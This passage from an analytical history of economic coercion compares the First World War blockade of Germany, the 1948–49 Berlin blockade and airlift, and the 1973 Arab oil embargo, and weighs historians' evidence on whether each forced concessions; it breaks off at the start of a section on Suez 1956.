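Better evidence comes from the heights and weights of schoolchildren, which German doctors had recorded for years, and not for propaganda. *War, Blockades, and Hunger* (Cox, 2013) analyses a forgotten volume of these records covering 1914 to 1924, except 1915. The volume gives averages for groups of pupils, based on 590,088 measurements. Cox used the type of school as a sign of social class, because rich and poor children went to different types. She then estimated how far each year's measurements differed from those of 1914, allowing for age, sex, class and place.

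German children were hardly shorter in 1916 than before the war. By 1918 they were 1.8 centimetres shorter on average, and in 1919 they weighed 0.57 kilograms less. The loss of height was about a third of the 5-centimetre gap between working-class and upper-class children. Working-class children suffered most and were at their shortest in 1918, when middle- and upper-class children had already recovered a little, perhaps through the black market. Working-class children also recovered fastest after the war, with the help of foreign food aid, and by 1923 they were taller than working-class children had been in 1914.

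These measurements make it hard to dismiss the hunger as propaganda. They also fit the timing of the deaths, which rose most steeply after 1916. Cox attributes the deprivation to the blockade, but children's heights can't be used to tell whether food was short because the blockade stopped imports or because German farmers held back their crops.

### The submarine counter-blockade

Germany's surface fleet was too weak to blockade Britain in return, so in February 1915 German submarines began sinking merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. In May one of them sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. The Kaiser then forbade attacks on passenger ships, and in September the navy suspended the campaign around Britain.

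In December 1916, during the turnip winter, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the German naval staff, argued for resuming unrestricted submarine warfare. He calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would deter at least two-fifths of neutral ships from sailing to Britain, and that British sea traffic would fall by 39 per cent within five months. Britain would then run out of food, face riots and have to ask for peace. The German government accepted this in January 1917, and the campaign started on 1 February.

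For four months German submarines sank an average of 629,862 tons of shipping a month, more than Holtzendorff had asked for. The British naval chief, Admiral John Jellicoe, warned the war cabinet of disaster. But Holtzendorff had predicted the sinkings much better than Britain's response. The British began sending merchant ships in convoys protected by warships, and 99.1 per cent of the 16,693 ships that sailed this way to or from Britain arrived safely. Britain also rationed food and ploughed up more land, could still buy American grain on American credit, and never asked for peace.

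The campaign also brought the United States into the war. The American government broke off relations with Germany two days after the campaign started. Germany's secret offer of an alliance to Mexico added to American anger, but the sinking of American ships was the main reason the United States declared war in April. By November 1918 about two million American soldiers were in France. The United States also helped to cut off the supplies through neutral countries that Bethmann Hollweg believed had saved Germany in 1916.

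Hunger at home probably made the gamble more attractive, but it did not persuade the German government to accept the peace the Allies wanted. A target under severe pressure may concede, but it may also take a risk it would otherwise have refused.

### The blockade and the defeat

Kramer and Pape, who judges that the blockade failed as a sanction, agree that German civilians did not force their government to give in. At the end of September 1918 the German high command told the government to seek an armistice. Its last great offensives had failed, the Allies were advancing and Germany's ally Bulgaria was collapsing. According to Kramer, civilian morale played no part in this decision. The blockade was almost complete by then, yet the food situation was somewhat better than in the turnip winter. A nationalist member of the Reichstag told an inquiry in 1927 that it had been fearful since 1916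 but not bad enough to justify suddenly abandoning the war.

Eric Osborne, in *Britain's Economic Blockade of Germany* (2004), gives hunger a much larger role and argues that it broke civilian morale. Kramer objects that this relies on later statements by the two top generals, Hindenburg and Ludendorff, who had an interest in blaming civilians because they claimed that the home front had "stabbed in the back" an army that could have fought on. Osborne also blames the blockade for the fall in iron production. Kramer calls this nonsensical, because high-grade Swedish ore was still available and the industry's real problem was a lack of workers.

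In *The First World War: An Agrarian Interpretation* (1989), Avner Offer treats food and farmland as central to the war, but he holds that Germans went hungry without starving. Niall Ferguson, whom Cox quotes, considers the idea that Germany was starved into defeat "almost certainly wrong". Cox's evidence of stunted children is compatible with Ferguson's view.

Conditions at home and at the front were partly linked, however. Kramer writes that combat troops had no serious nutritional deficiencies, but Rubner reported that in the last year of the war the authorities had cut the food of soldiers behind the front and imposed hardships on the army itself to help civilians. Soldiers also had families in the hungry cities. It is difficult to measure how much this contributed to the army's disintegration in 1918. The high command's decision doesn't settle the question, because the generals may not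 have mentioned every reason the army weakened.

There is a stronger case that the blockade worked as denial, by keeping war materials from Germany. Germany had imported 90 per cent of its oil before the war, mostly from the United States, and conquering Romania replaced only part of it. In October 1918 Crown Prince Rupprecht, an army group commander, warned that the air force would be grounded within two months if Austria left the alliance and Romanian petrol stopped coming. Lorries were already short of fuel, and rubber and lubricants were running out. Kramer considers these shortages more decisive than the lack of food, but attributes them mostly to the Allies' ownership of the resources. Shortages of other materials were less critical, and Germany still had enough non-ferrous metals, such as copper, for at least another year of munitions. Even without the blockade, Germany would have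 been fighting a coalition with many more men and guns.

### After the armistice

The armistice of 11 November 1918 required Germany to hand over its submarines and much of its artillery and to let Allied troops occupy the Rhineland. It also kept the blockade in place, though the Allies promised to consider supplying food. The official reason was to stop Germany from resuming the war. Cundy (2015), in *A "Weapon of Starvation"*, argues that the Allies also kept it up to compel Germany to accept the peace treaty. The title quotes Winston Churchill, who as Secretary of State for War told Parliament in March 1919 that using this weapon after the fighting had stopped was repugnant, but that it should continue until Germany accepted just terms.

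Accounts differ on how bad the hunger was in these months. American troops who reached the Rhine in December 1918 found the people well fed. Kramer adds that the German army was holding 1.5 million tons of food while farmers and companies hoarded more, but he accepts that urban working-class families lived in famine conditions for months. Rubmann complained in January 1919 that foreigners judged Germany by its coast and its farming districts, not by Berlin or Saxony. The low weights Cox found for 1919 support Rubmann.

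Estimates of deaths from the blockade are weak. Cundy, citing the historian N. P. Howard, writes that a third of more than 750,000 deaths came after the armistice. The German count of 763,000 cannot support this, because the authorities announced it only five weeks after the armistice and it covered deaths only to the end of 1918. Another estimate puts the deaths after the armistice at around 100,000.

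The Allies first tied food to a demand for ships in January 1919, when they agreed at Trier that Germany could import 200,000 tons of bread grain and 70,000 tons of pork if it put its merchant fleet at their disposal. Little happened for two months. France wanted Germany's gold kept for reparations rather than spent on food. The Germans feared getting too little in return for the ships, and in early March they broke off talks because nobody would guarantee supplies to last until the next harvest. The Allies then offered a regular supply and let Germany pay partly in gold. Germany agreed at Brussels on 14 March to deliver the ships, and the first food arrived later that month.

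This is the clearest case of compliance in the blockade. The Allies asked for something specific, Germany needed the food, and the exchange went through once the Germans had better reason to believe they would get it. In terms of the inequality, the Allies succeeded by raising q. They were also dealing with a government that had already lost the war and could not defend its ships.

The treaty was a much larger demand, and the blockade was no longer the only threat behind it. In June 1919 the Allies gave Germany until the evening of the 23rd to accept, and threatened to march further into the country if it refused. The chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, had already resigned rather than sign, and the army's leaders advised that resistance in the west was hopeless. The new government gave in shortly before the deadline.

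By the signing on 28 June, Germany had imported 346,029 tons of grain, flour and fodder under the agreements, so the blockade was no longer starving it as it had in the winter. Germany could expect the food to stop again if it refused to sign, and the memory of that winter must have influenced the members of parliament who voted to sign. But the threat of invasion explains the concession better, so the blockade fails Pape's test. Cundy's argument is about what the Allies intended, not what made Germany sign. The German parliament ratified the treaty on 9 July, and the Allies lifted the blockade three days later.

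## The Berlin blockade and airlift, 1948–1949

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals between western Germany and West Berlin. The four powers occupying Germany after the Second World War had divided the country into zones and its capital into sectors. West Berlin, made up of the American, British and French sectors, had more than two million people and lay about a hundred miles inside the Soviet zone. It had enough food and coal for a few weeks. Britain and the United States, which had withheld food from Germany in 1919 until it agreed to give up its ships, now supplied the city by air. The Soviet Union reopened the routes in May 1949 without getting what it had wanted. The closure was not a blockade in the legal sense, because the two sides were not at war.

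### What the Soviet Union wanted

In the spring of 1948 the three Western powers agreed in London to merge their zones, introduce a new currency and prepare a West German state. Stalin feared a strong Germany on the side of his capitalist enemies. Harrington's *The Air Force Can Deliver Anything*, a history written for the United States Air Force, recounts that Soviet leaders decided in March to restrict Western traffic to Berlin step by step until the West gave up this plan. When the German communist leader Wilhelm Pieck told Stalin later that month that he would be glad if the Western powers left the city, Stalin replied that "maybe we'll drive them out".

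Harrington thinks Stalin had not thought his aims through. Stalin was using Berlin as leverage over western Germany, and if the Western powers left, he would gain the city but lose that leverage. Even so, a retreat might have wrecked Western plans for western Germany, because few West German politicians would then have relied on Western protection.

The new currency triggered the blockade. On 20 June the Western powers introduced the Deutsche Mark in their zones but not in Berlin. Two days later the Soviet authorities announced their own currency reform, which covered the whole city. Accepting it would have meant conceding that Berlin belonged to the Soviet zone, so on 23 June the Western commanders brought in Deutsche Marks stamped with a B. Early the next morning the Soviet authorities stopped rail traffic between the western zones and Berlin.

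The Soviet authorities also halted road and barge traffic, cut off West Berlin's electricity from the east and banned sales of food to it from the surrounding zone. They left the air routes open, the elevated railway kept running throughout the city, and people could still walk from one sector to another. They issued no ultimatum and officially blamed "technical difficulties". This let the Soviet Union back down without embarrassment, but left the West unsure what would end the closure. Lucius Clay, the American military governor, at first thought they only wanted to frighten Berliners out of accepting the new money.

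### The air corridors

Miller (1998) explains in *To Save a City* that no formal agreement guaranteed the Western powers access to Berlin by land. They had relied on working arrangements for particular roads, trains and barges. Aircraft were covered by a four-power agreement of 30 November 1945, meant mainly to prevent collisions. It created three 20-mile-wide corridors linking Berlin with Hamburg, Frankfurt and the Hanover area, which Western aircraft could use without giving notice. The original proposal had included three more corridors, to Warsaw, Prague and Copenhagen, but the Soviet side thought three were enough.

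Harrington doubts that the written agreement saved the city, since the Soviet Union ignored written agreements about surface traffic. He thinks it mattered more who would have to use force first. The Soviet Union had blocked the road, like the parked car in Schelling's example, so the West could reopen the land routes only by fighting, and Soviet troops could stop an armed convoy just by blowing up a bridge. In the air, the West could keep flying unless the Soviet Union attacked the planes, at the risk of war with the only country that had atomic bombs.

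At the end of June President Truman decided to send B-29 bombers, a type that could carry atomic bombs, to Britain. He did not disclose whether these planes had any. Soviet forces harassed the transport planes without shooting any down. HistoryNet reports 733 incidents, including close passes by fighters, radio interference and searchlights aimed at cockpits.

Soviet troops surrounded West Berlin, but they could not close the last route, by air, without an act of war. When closing a chokepoint requires force, the coercer's power is limited by its willingness to fight. The Soviet Union had earlier insisted that the city be divided into sectors and that each power feed its own. As a result, the Western powers already had a supply network in place, and Soviet officials could not interfere with it once the planes had landed.

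### The airlift in numbers

In normal times the city received about 13,500 tons of goods a day. According to HistoryNet, American planners first put the daily minimum at 3,439 tons, with 2,000 of coal and 1,439 of food. *Coal, Calories and Candy Bombers* (2018), by British government historians, gives an initial estimate of 4,500 tons, which rose to 5,000 by the autumn.

Fuel probably accounts for most of the difference between such estimates. The Washington Times (2014) breaks down a third estimate into 1,534 tons of food, enough for 1,990 calories per person, and 3,475 tons of coal and petrol. This is only 95 tons more food than in the first estimate, but 1,475 tons more fuel. The food needed to keep people alive does not vary much, but a city's need for coal depends on the season and on how many factories and homes it tries to supply. Small differences mean little because some sources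 use metric tonnes, which are a tenth heavier than American tons.

The first American planes, twin-engined C-47s, carried about 3 tons each, and the C-54s that replaced them carried about 10. Delivering 4,500 tons a day at 10 tons a flight requires 450 flights, or one landing every 3.2 minutes, day and night. The table shows the same calculation for the first estimate and for 5,620 tons, the two air forces' daily target by December.

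| Tons a day | Flights at 3 tons | One landing every | Flights at 10 tons | One landing every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,439 | 1,146 | 75 seconds | 344 | 4.2 minutes |
| 4,500 | 1,500 | 58 seconds | 450 | 3.2 minutes |
| 5,620 | 1,873 | 46 seconds | 562 | 2.6 minutes |

The task was probably impossible with C-47s alone. Air & Space's *Moments and Milestones* uses a figure of a thousand flights a day, or one every 90 seconds, and remarks that Stalin would have expected the airlift to fail if he had done the calculation. Soviet observers counted the flights, and Müller-Toovey, Hansen and colleagues report in *Blockaded Victors*, a collection of essays by museum historians, that these observers expected the airlift to collapse by winter at the latest.

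An American colonel calculated that supplying West Berlin by air would take 225 C-54s, each making two round trips a day, for a total of 450 daily flights. By April 1949 the United States had committed 312 of its 444 C-54s, including those under repair or being used for training. An airlift could not replace shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, where one large oil tanker can carry as much as West Berlin needed in two months.

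General William Tunner, who took over at the end of July, ran the airlift like a conveyor belt. Planes entered the southern corridor three minutes apart. At that rate one corridor could bring in 480 planes a day, just over the 450 required, if nothing went wrong. More planes came in through the northern corridor, and most went home through the central one. A pilot who missed his landing took his cargo back to base instead of circling and delaying the planes behind him. Tunner also made crews stay beside their planes during unloading, which cut the average stop in Berlin from 75 minutes to 30.

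Deliveries rose from about 3,900 tons a day in August 1948 to 5,500 in January 1949 and 7,800 in April. The record came at Easter, when 1,398 flights brought in 12,941 tons of coal in 24 hours, with a landing every 62 seconds. Tunner had planned the effort as a competition between his units. By the time the airlift ended in September, about 278,100 flights had delivered some 2,326,500 tons, an average of 8.4 tons per flight. At that load, delivering 4,500 tons a day would take nearly 540 flights, or one every 2.7 minutes.

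### The winter

These totals make the airlift's success look more certain than it was. November brought thick fog, and on one day 42 planes left for Berlin but only one landed. By early January the city had enough coal for about three weeks, the minimum reserve planners had wanted for the end of February. For ten days they cut food deliveries to make room for more coal.

West Berlin got through the winter partly because its homes went almost unheated. The city government had asked for 750 pounds of coal per household, but the British thought the airlift could manage 300 at most. Most families got 25. Even 300 pounds per household would have required 130,000 tons, and total stocks at the end of December were 70,000. A British official later wrote that the airlift would have failed if the authorities had distributed the planned amount. The winter was also unusually mild.

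Daily rations averaged between 1,600 and 1,880 calories, and homes had electricity for at most four hours a day. The blockade did not lead to mass deaths like those of the First World War. In the British sector, the death rate in the summer of 1948 was 11.4 per thousand, compared with 14.9 two years earlier. That figure predates the winter, but Harrington says that health remained good throughout the blockade. The British also flew out more than 50,000 people, many of them children.

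### Goods that came overland

William Stivers's *The Incomplete Blockade* (1997) challenged the popular account that planes alone kept a sealed city alive. According to Harrington, Stivers estimated that perhaps a fifth of the goods reaching West Berlin came from East Berlin or the Soviet zone, partly through smuggling and partly through trade that the Soviet authorities allowed. Paul Steege's *Black Market, Cold War* (2007) likewise follows Berliners across a city that the world saw as "absolutely divided", in the words of Blackwell's synopsis.

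Müller-Toovey and colleagues report that some 200,000 people crossed between the sectors every day and that many brought goods back. West Berliners also took trains into the countryside and returned with sacks of potatoes. Between July and October they brought in an estimated 73,000 tons of food. The police did not start checking private vehicles until October or put up effective road barriers until February 1949. A Publishers Weekly review of the historian Joseph Pearson's book *Sweet Victory* quotes him as saying that "in effect" there was no blockade.

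The 73,000 tons come to about 590 tons a day, or roughly 40 per cent of the planners' minimum for food. But almost two-thirds of this was potatoes and other vegetables, which are mostly water, while the planes brought flour and dried food, so its share of the calories must have been much smaller. People carrying goods in rucksacks also could not supply a power station. Pearson's claim is hard to reconcile with the dark, unheated homes, or with unemployment, which rose from about 47,000 to 164,000 during the blockade. If Stivers is right, four-fifths of the goods still came by air. But supplies were so tight in January that the city might not have managed without the other fifth.

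The blockade was incomplete partly because the Soviet zone traded with West Berlin, and a complete closure would have hurt both. The Soviet authorities don't seem to have planned to starve the city, since they offered food to any West Berliner who registered for rations in the east. Each person who accepted would have depended somewhat less on the Western powers. Origins' *The Berlin Airlift* puts the number who accepted at 21,000 in the first two weeks and 103,000 at the peak in March 1949, about 5 per cent of the population. Some refused on principle and some doubted that the food would arrive. Others already had enough through the gaps in the blockade, which therefore weakened the Soviet offer as well as easing the shortage.

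### The talks and the counter-blockade

The blockade came closest to success in August 1948, when the Western ambassadors negotiated with Stalin in Moscow. They were willing to accept the eastern mark as Berlin's only currency if all four powers controlled it jointly. That would have met much of Stalin's demand on the currency, but he held out for more because he expected winter to stop the airlift. He also told the ambassadors that he did not intend to force them out. The encyclopedia article *Berlin Blockade* calls this disinformation, given what he had said to Pieck. A government that suspected this had to expect more demands after a concession on the currency. By November the airlift was working, and the Western powers refused to negotiate under pressure.

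The Western powers also applied pressure. From the summer of 1948 they stopped deliveries of coal and steel from western Germany to the Soviet zone, and in 1949 they made it harder for East Berliners to buy goods in West Berlin. Historians disagree about how much this counter-blockade achieved. Müller-Toovey and colleagues think it had little impact because it was effective only in Berlin. But Origins says that the Soviet Union could not support its part of Germany without Western supplies, and that this was one reason it agreed to negotiate. Neither source gives figures for the damage.

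Early in 1949 Stalin gave an interview in which he dropped his insistence on the eastern mark. American and Soviet diplomats at the United Nations, Philip Jessup and Yakov Malik, then met eight times between February and May. They agreed that both sides would lift their restrictions on 12 May and that the four foreign ministers would meet in Paris on 23 May to discuss Germany. The agreement covered Western restrictions on trade with the whole Soviet zone as well as with East Berlin. This suggests the counter-blockade had some effect outside the city, though not that it was decisive.

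The airlift explains why the Western powers did not have to give in, but it did not by itself give Stalin a reason to end the blockade. In January 1949 Western planners assumed that the blockade could last another two years or more, and by 1952 the airlift would have needed every C-54 in the American air force. By spring, however, Stalin could no longer expect the city to run out of coal, while the counter-blockade and the bad publicity continued. The airlift and the overland goods together probably removed his hope of winning, and the counter-blockade and bad publicity then gave him reason to settle. It is hard to say how much each mattered, because the counter-blockade tightened during the same months that the airlift survived the winter. The Soviet archives that might answer the question remain closed.

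The blockade strengthened the Western cooperation it was supposed to prevent. The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO in April 1949, during the blockade. According to the University of Birmingham's *Cold War History*, many Germans, above all in West Berlin, came to see the Americans as protectors instead of occupiers. The Western powers had begun work on both NATO and a West German state before the blockade, but the blockade made both easier to justify. In return for reopening the routes, the Soviet Union got an end to the counter-blockade and a conference on the future of Germany, which opened on the day the West German state came into being.

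## The Arab oil embargo, 1973–1974

In October 1973 a group of Arab governments cut their oil production and stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands. They wanted Israel to leave the land it had occupied in the 1967 war. They only had to leave their own oil in the ground, whereas the Soviet Union could not close the air route to Berlin without using force. The Arab governments ended the embargo on the United States after five months, when Israel still held most of the land. By then the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, which is one reason many people remember the embargo as a success.

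### Two measures and a price rise

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and on 14 October the United States announced that it would supply Israel with weapons. Three days later, Arab oil ministers meeting in Kuwait agreed to cut production by 5 per cent, and then by another 5 per cent every month. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The oil weapon* (2005), they declared that the cuts would continue until Israel had left all the territory it took in 1967 and the Palestinians had regained their "legitimate rights". If each cut took 5 per cent off the previous month's output, twelve cuts would have reduced output by 46 per cent.

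The embargo was separate from the general production cut. On 19 October President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid for Israel, and the Arab producers responded by stopping all oil shipments to the United States and, soon after, to the Netherlands. The Dutch government had publicly blamed Egypt and Syria for the war. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte 2004) reports that it had also secretly sent Israel ammunition and spare parts. The producers promised normal supplies to countries they classed as friendly, such as Britain. Most others, including Japan, faced the general cut.

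The general production cut was also meant to make the embargo work. Arab states had embargoed the United States, Britain and West Germany in 1967 without reducing production, and those countries kept receiving Arab oil.

The price rise came from a separate decision by members of OPEC, a wider organisation that included Iran and Venezuela. On 16 October they raised the price by 70 per cent, to just over $5 a barrel, and it later reached about $12. OPEC did not offer a lower price to countries that changed their policy on Israel.

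Estimates of the lost oil supply differ. CSIS's *The Arab Oil Embargo* (2013), a commentary from an American think tank, puts the net loss at about 4 million barrels a day, or 7 per cent of earlier consumption. Oil & Gas Journal gives 5 per cent, for effectively two months, and describes this as too little to explain a fourfold price rise without hoarding, speculation and a lack of spare capacity. The economist Joel Darmstadter, writing in the environmental and energy policy magazine Resources, says OPEC's output hardly changed. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because losing 4 million barrels a day for two months lowers the yearly average by only about 0.7 million.

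### Why the embargo barely selected

Suppose that two countries each use 100 barrels of oil a day, half from Arab producers and half from others. The Arab producers refuse to sell to the first country but pump as much as before. They can sell all 100 of their barrels to the second country, which frees the other producers' 100 barrels for the first. Both countries still get all the oil they need, at the cost of some extra freight. If the Arab producers also cut their output by 10 per cent, 190 barrels are left, and each country gets 95 if oil companies spread the shortage evenly. The embargo would single out the first country only if it needed more oil than all the other producers could sell it.

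Seven large companies, five of them American, handled much of the world's oil trade. *The Reckoning*, a chapter of Sampson's history of these companies, describes how they obeyed the embargo for fear of losing their concessions, but sent the embargoed countries oil from elsewhere. Shell called its principle for sharing the shortage "equal misery". On 21 October Britain's prime minister, Edward Heath, summoned the heads of Shell and BP to his country house and told them not to cut supplies to Britain. He backed down after BP's chairman, whose company was half state-owned, replied that he would need written instructions on which other countries should go short.

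On 30 November Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch minister for economic affairs, told the cabinet that oil supplies would be 60 per cent lower in December than a year earlier, and 50 per cent lower in January. Two-thirds of Dutch oil came from countries enforcing the embargo. But Shell trebled its deliveries from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, and Sampson reports that the Dutch shortage was no worse than the average for all countries. His claim rests partly on a paper from Shell, but Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who analysed the figures for the US Senate, also concluded that the oil companies had frustrated the purpose of the embargo. The Dutch government banned Sunday driving in November and later rationed petrol for only three weeks.

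American imports of Arab oil fell by 98 per cent, from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000 by February 1974. The country's total oil supply fell by 7.4 per cent, about the same as the CSIS estimate for the world. This similarity is weak evidence of rerouting, because Arab oil had made up only about 7 per cent of American consumption. Total supply would have fallen about as much if the companies had replaced none of it. The Netherlands is a better test, because it would have lost most of its oil without rerouting.

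Rerouting lowered q in the inequality, the probability that conceding would end the harm. A government that changed its policy on Israel could expect about as much oil as one that did not, at the same price. The importing countries might have restored production by conceding together, but a country that conceded nothing would have benefited too.

The argument depends on oil travelling by ship and on other producers having enough to sell. It does not apply to a buyer at the end of a pipeline, as Germany was in 2022, or to the closing of a strait, which takes oil away from friends and enemies alike. A few companies, rather than the market alone, also decided how the oil was shared. Sampson thinks that if the cuts had continued, the companies would have had to decide whether to send Venezuelan oil to Europe and leave less for the United States. Stobaugh added that the embargo would have been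 harder to enforce if Saudi Arabia had sold to a hundred companies instead of four.

### The queues in the United States

Some American motorists queued for an hour or more to buy petrol, although the country had lost only about 7 percent of its oil. Government policy was partly responsible. The Nixon administration's price controls, in place since 1971, kept American crude cheap, which discouraged production and encouraged consumption. According to CSIS, there were local shortages in the summer of 1973, before the war. During the embargo, officials allocated fuel according to past consumption, so it could not easily go where people now needed it most.

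The rules on allocating crude may even have kept oil out of the country. In Time's *Facing the Shortage Alone*, a Phillips Petroleum spokesman said that several large companies were holding back imports because of the rules. The big companies complained mainly about having to sell oil to large rivals. Most oilmen denied diverting unusual amounts of oil elsewhere.

The economic damage was serious all the same. CSIS cites an estimate that the price shock shrank the American economy by about 2.5 per cent, and unemployment rose from 4.9 per cent in 1973 to 8.5 per cent in 1975. The hardship did not turn Americans against Israel. Oil & Gas Journal reports that polls showed more sympathy for Israel during the embargo than after it, and that Americans blamed the oil companies more than the Arab countries.

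### Licklider's five countries

Earlier research on sanctions suggested that the embargo would fail, but many well-informed observers at the time thought it was succeeding. *The Power of Oil* (Licklider, 1988) compares the responses of five governments, chosen to differ as much as possible in how dependent they were on Middle Eastern oil and how the Arab producers treated them. Licklider used documents in English and interviews to trace each country's policy on the Arab-Israeli conflict from 1967 to 1982, then considered other explanations for any change.

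| Country | Why he chose it | What it did in late 1973 | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Under embargo | Signed a European statement on Israeli withdrawal | Would almost certainly have happened anyway |
| Britain | Classed as friendly | Stopped arms sales to both sides and refused the US use of its bases | Policy on the conflict did not change |
| Canada | Least dependent on Middle Eastern oil | Abstained on a UN resolution on the Palestinians like one it had opposed in 1972 | Probably decided already |
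| Japan | Most dependent on Middle Eastern oil | Called for full Israeli withdrawal | Mostly a restatement |
| United States | Only country able to influence Israel on these issues | Began intensive mediation | Probably much the same without the embargo |

Licklider used a five-level scale to judge how much a change mattered. From lowest to highest, the levels are verbal disagreement with Israel, better relations with its enemies, symbolic gestures against it, economic coercion and military force. The producers formally demanded that other countries force Israel to withdraw, which falls in the top two levels, but almost everything they got was at the bottom of the scale.

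His explanation is that the oil weapon never put enough pressure on decision-makers. Most of them had helped set the existing policy, and no prominent politician in any of the five countries seems to have changed their mind. Business groups pushed for a more pro-Arab line but had little influence. No major party attacked its government for mishandling the crisis, no election was close, and nobody lost office over it. Giving way would also have looked like obeying a foreign threat. This is the same problem as when H is large for the population but small for the cabinet.

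After the embargo, all five governments spoke more favourably of the Palestinians. Licklider attributes this mainly to the wealth that high oil prices brought to Arab countries, which became important customers. Hardly any of the Dutch, Canadians and Americans he interviewed mentioned fear of another cut-off, but officials have good reason to deny being coerced, which weakens this evidence. When the Netherlands later moved its embassy out of Jerusalem, its foreign minister admitted to parliament that Arab pressure had "weighed very heavily".

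The study is also inconsistent about what the producers wanted. Licklider says in one place that they asked Europe and Japan for rhetorical concessions, and in another that they asked them to coerce Israel economically and militarily. If the producers mainly wanted statements, the oil weapon was more successful than his verdict implies.

### The statements of November 1973

On 6 November the nine members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, called on Israel to end its occupation of the territory it had taken in 1967 and said that a peace settlement should take account of the Palestinians' legitimate rights. Twelve days later the producers exempted all of them except the Netherlands from the December cut. The members had changed only their stated position, and several had changed it little, even though the sequence looks like a concession followed by a reward. The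 Dutch had voted for a similar United Nations resolution in 1972, and their foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, had wanted to move in this direction before the war.

Dutch archives suggest a somewhat larger shift. Hellema and colleagues conclude that the cabinet came to accept that Israel must leave all the occupied territory. It never said this openly, and a foreign ministry spokesman who said so publicly lost his post. The embargo continued anyway. By December Van der Stoel had decided that political concessions to the Arab countries achieved nothing, and the government offered no more for the time being.

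The Arab producers treated Japan in much the same way. Japan issued a statement very like the European one on the same day, and the next day Saudi Arabia and Kuwait declared Japan unfriendly. The producers then left it out of the exemption from the December cut, which caused near panic in Tokyo. They apparently asked Japan to break off diplomatic and economic relations with Israel, give the Arabs military assistance and press the United States to change its policy. On 22 November Japan called for Israel to withdraw from all the territory, supported Palestinian self-determination and threatened to reconsider its policy towards Israel. It also promised Arab countries up to $3.3 billion in aid, though it apparently failed to deliver much of this.

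Oil is by far the best explanation for the timing and tougher wording of Japan's second statement, even though Japan was already one of the more pro-Arab industrial countries. But Japan met none of the four demands and never carried out its threat, and the producers still reclassified it as friendly on 25 December.

European governments refused to let American planes use their bases to resupply Israel. Licklider counts this refusal as the one effect of the oil weapon that might have gone beyond rhetoric. But the American airlift began before the first production cut, so the earliest refusals must have come from fear of a cut-off or from other motives, such as a wish to stay out of the war.

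The embargo's effect on American mediation is harder to judge, because policy did change. Before the war the United States had been content to leave matters as they were. Afterwards Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, spent months negotiating, and in January 1974 Israel agreed to pull its troops back to the east side of the Suez Canal. The war alone could explain this change. Israeli forces had crossed the canal and almost surrounded an Egyptian army, the Soviet Union had threatened to intervene, and the United States had put its own forces on alert.

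Licklider argues that Kissinger worried more about the Soviet Union than about oil, and that the aims of American policy predated 1973. The embargo began within two weeks of the war's start, so timing cannot be used to separate their effects. The embargo probably gave Kissinger a reason to hurry, since the producers wanted to see progress before they lifted it. It did not end American support for Israel. In 1975, the United States promised Israel more weapons and guaranteed its oil supply in return for a further Israeli withdrawal.

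### How the embargo ended

The producers lowered their demands before they lifted the embargo. On 9 December they said they would accept a US-guaranteed timetable for Israeli withdrawal instead of the withdrawal itself. On 25 December they cancelled the production cut planned for January, and Saudi Arabia promised to raise output by 10 per cent. They ended the embargo on the United States in mid-March, soon after Israel completed its withdrawal from the canal. They had no timetable for withdrawal from the rest of the territory, and nothing had changed in Jerusalem or for the Palestinians.

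Continuing the embargo had its dangers. British documents released decades later indicate that the United States considered seizing oil fields in the Gulf. The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, warned the United Nations in April 1974 that uncontrolled price rises could cause a global recession and even a devastating war. Saudi Arabia had been reluctant to use oil as a weapon. Oil & Gas Journal argues that the Arab governments used it mainly to calm anger at home and protect their oil installations from sabotage. If so, they may never have expected Israel to withdraw. Licklider points out that the target governments nevertheless believed the threat for about two months and had to decide how to respond, so the episode is a test of whether such a threat works.

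Most states that withhold exports to coerce others lose money, but the Arab oil producers gained. A producer that sells 5 per cent less oil at four times the price earns 3.8 times as much. The price stayed high after the embargo ended, so the producers did not need to continue it to keep their higher revenue.

The embargo on the Netherlands lasted until 10 July 1974, although many Arab countries had stopped observing it by then. Diplomats told the Dutch government that Saudi Arabia was keeping it up to obstruct talks between Europe and the Arab states, a motive that had little to do with Dutch policy on Israel. When Dutch officials proposed a conciliatory letter to the Saudis, Van der Stoel refused, because it might suggest that the producers could still demand concessions for lifting the embargo.

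### Preparing for another embargo

The importing countries had failed to agree on sharing oil during the crisis. On 9 July 1974, a day before the embargo on the Netherlands ended, twelve of them agreed in principle to pool their supplies in a future emergency. This cooperation led to the International Energy Agency. The United States also built up a strategic reserve of crude oil.

RAND, an American research institute, judged another embargo in the 1970s "highly possible" in a report for the US defence department's research agency. It recommended influencing where American imports came from and preparing substitutes for any supplies that producers withheld. Changing suppliers would have done little against a selective embargo, which oil companies could already get round, and nothing against a rise in the world price. Prices doubled again in 1979–1980 after the revolution in Iran, without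 another Arab embargo.

High prices did more lasting damage to the producers' position. They made it worthwhile to drill in places such as the North Sea, and to build cars and power stations that used less oil. OPEC's oil revenue, adjusted for inflation, fell from $440 billion in 1974 to $340 billion in 1978, and by the mid-1980s its members had lost much of their market share to other producers.

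## Cases in which a cut-off was followed by submission

The Arab producers lifted their embargo without getting what they had demanded, but other cut-offs were followed by submission. Japan surrendered in 1945, Britain gave way in 1956, a new government in Lesotho gave way in 1986, and Nagorno-Karabakh fell in 2023. Because these cases are chosen for how they ended, they can show how a cut-off leads to submission, but not how often it does. If a hundred governments face cut-offs and five give way, a study of those five may find that all depended heavily on the supply they lost, but the other ninety-five may have depended on theirs just as much.

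### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel secretly planned to take the canal back by force. Israel invaded the Sinai peninsula on 29 October, and the British and French began their air attack two days later. The American government wanted all three to withdraw, and Britain soon needed American help to defend the pound.

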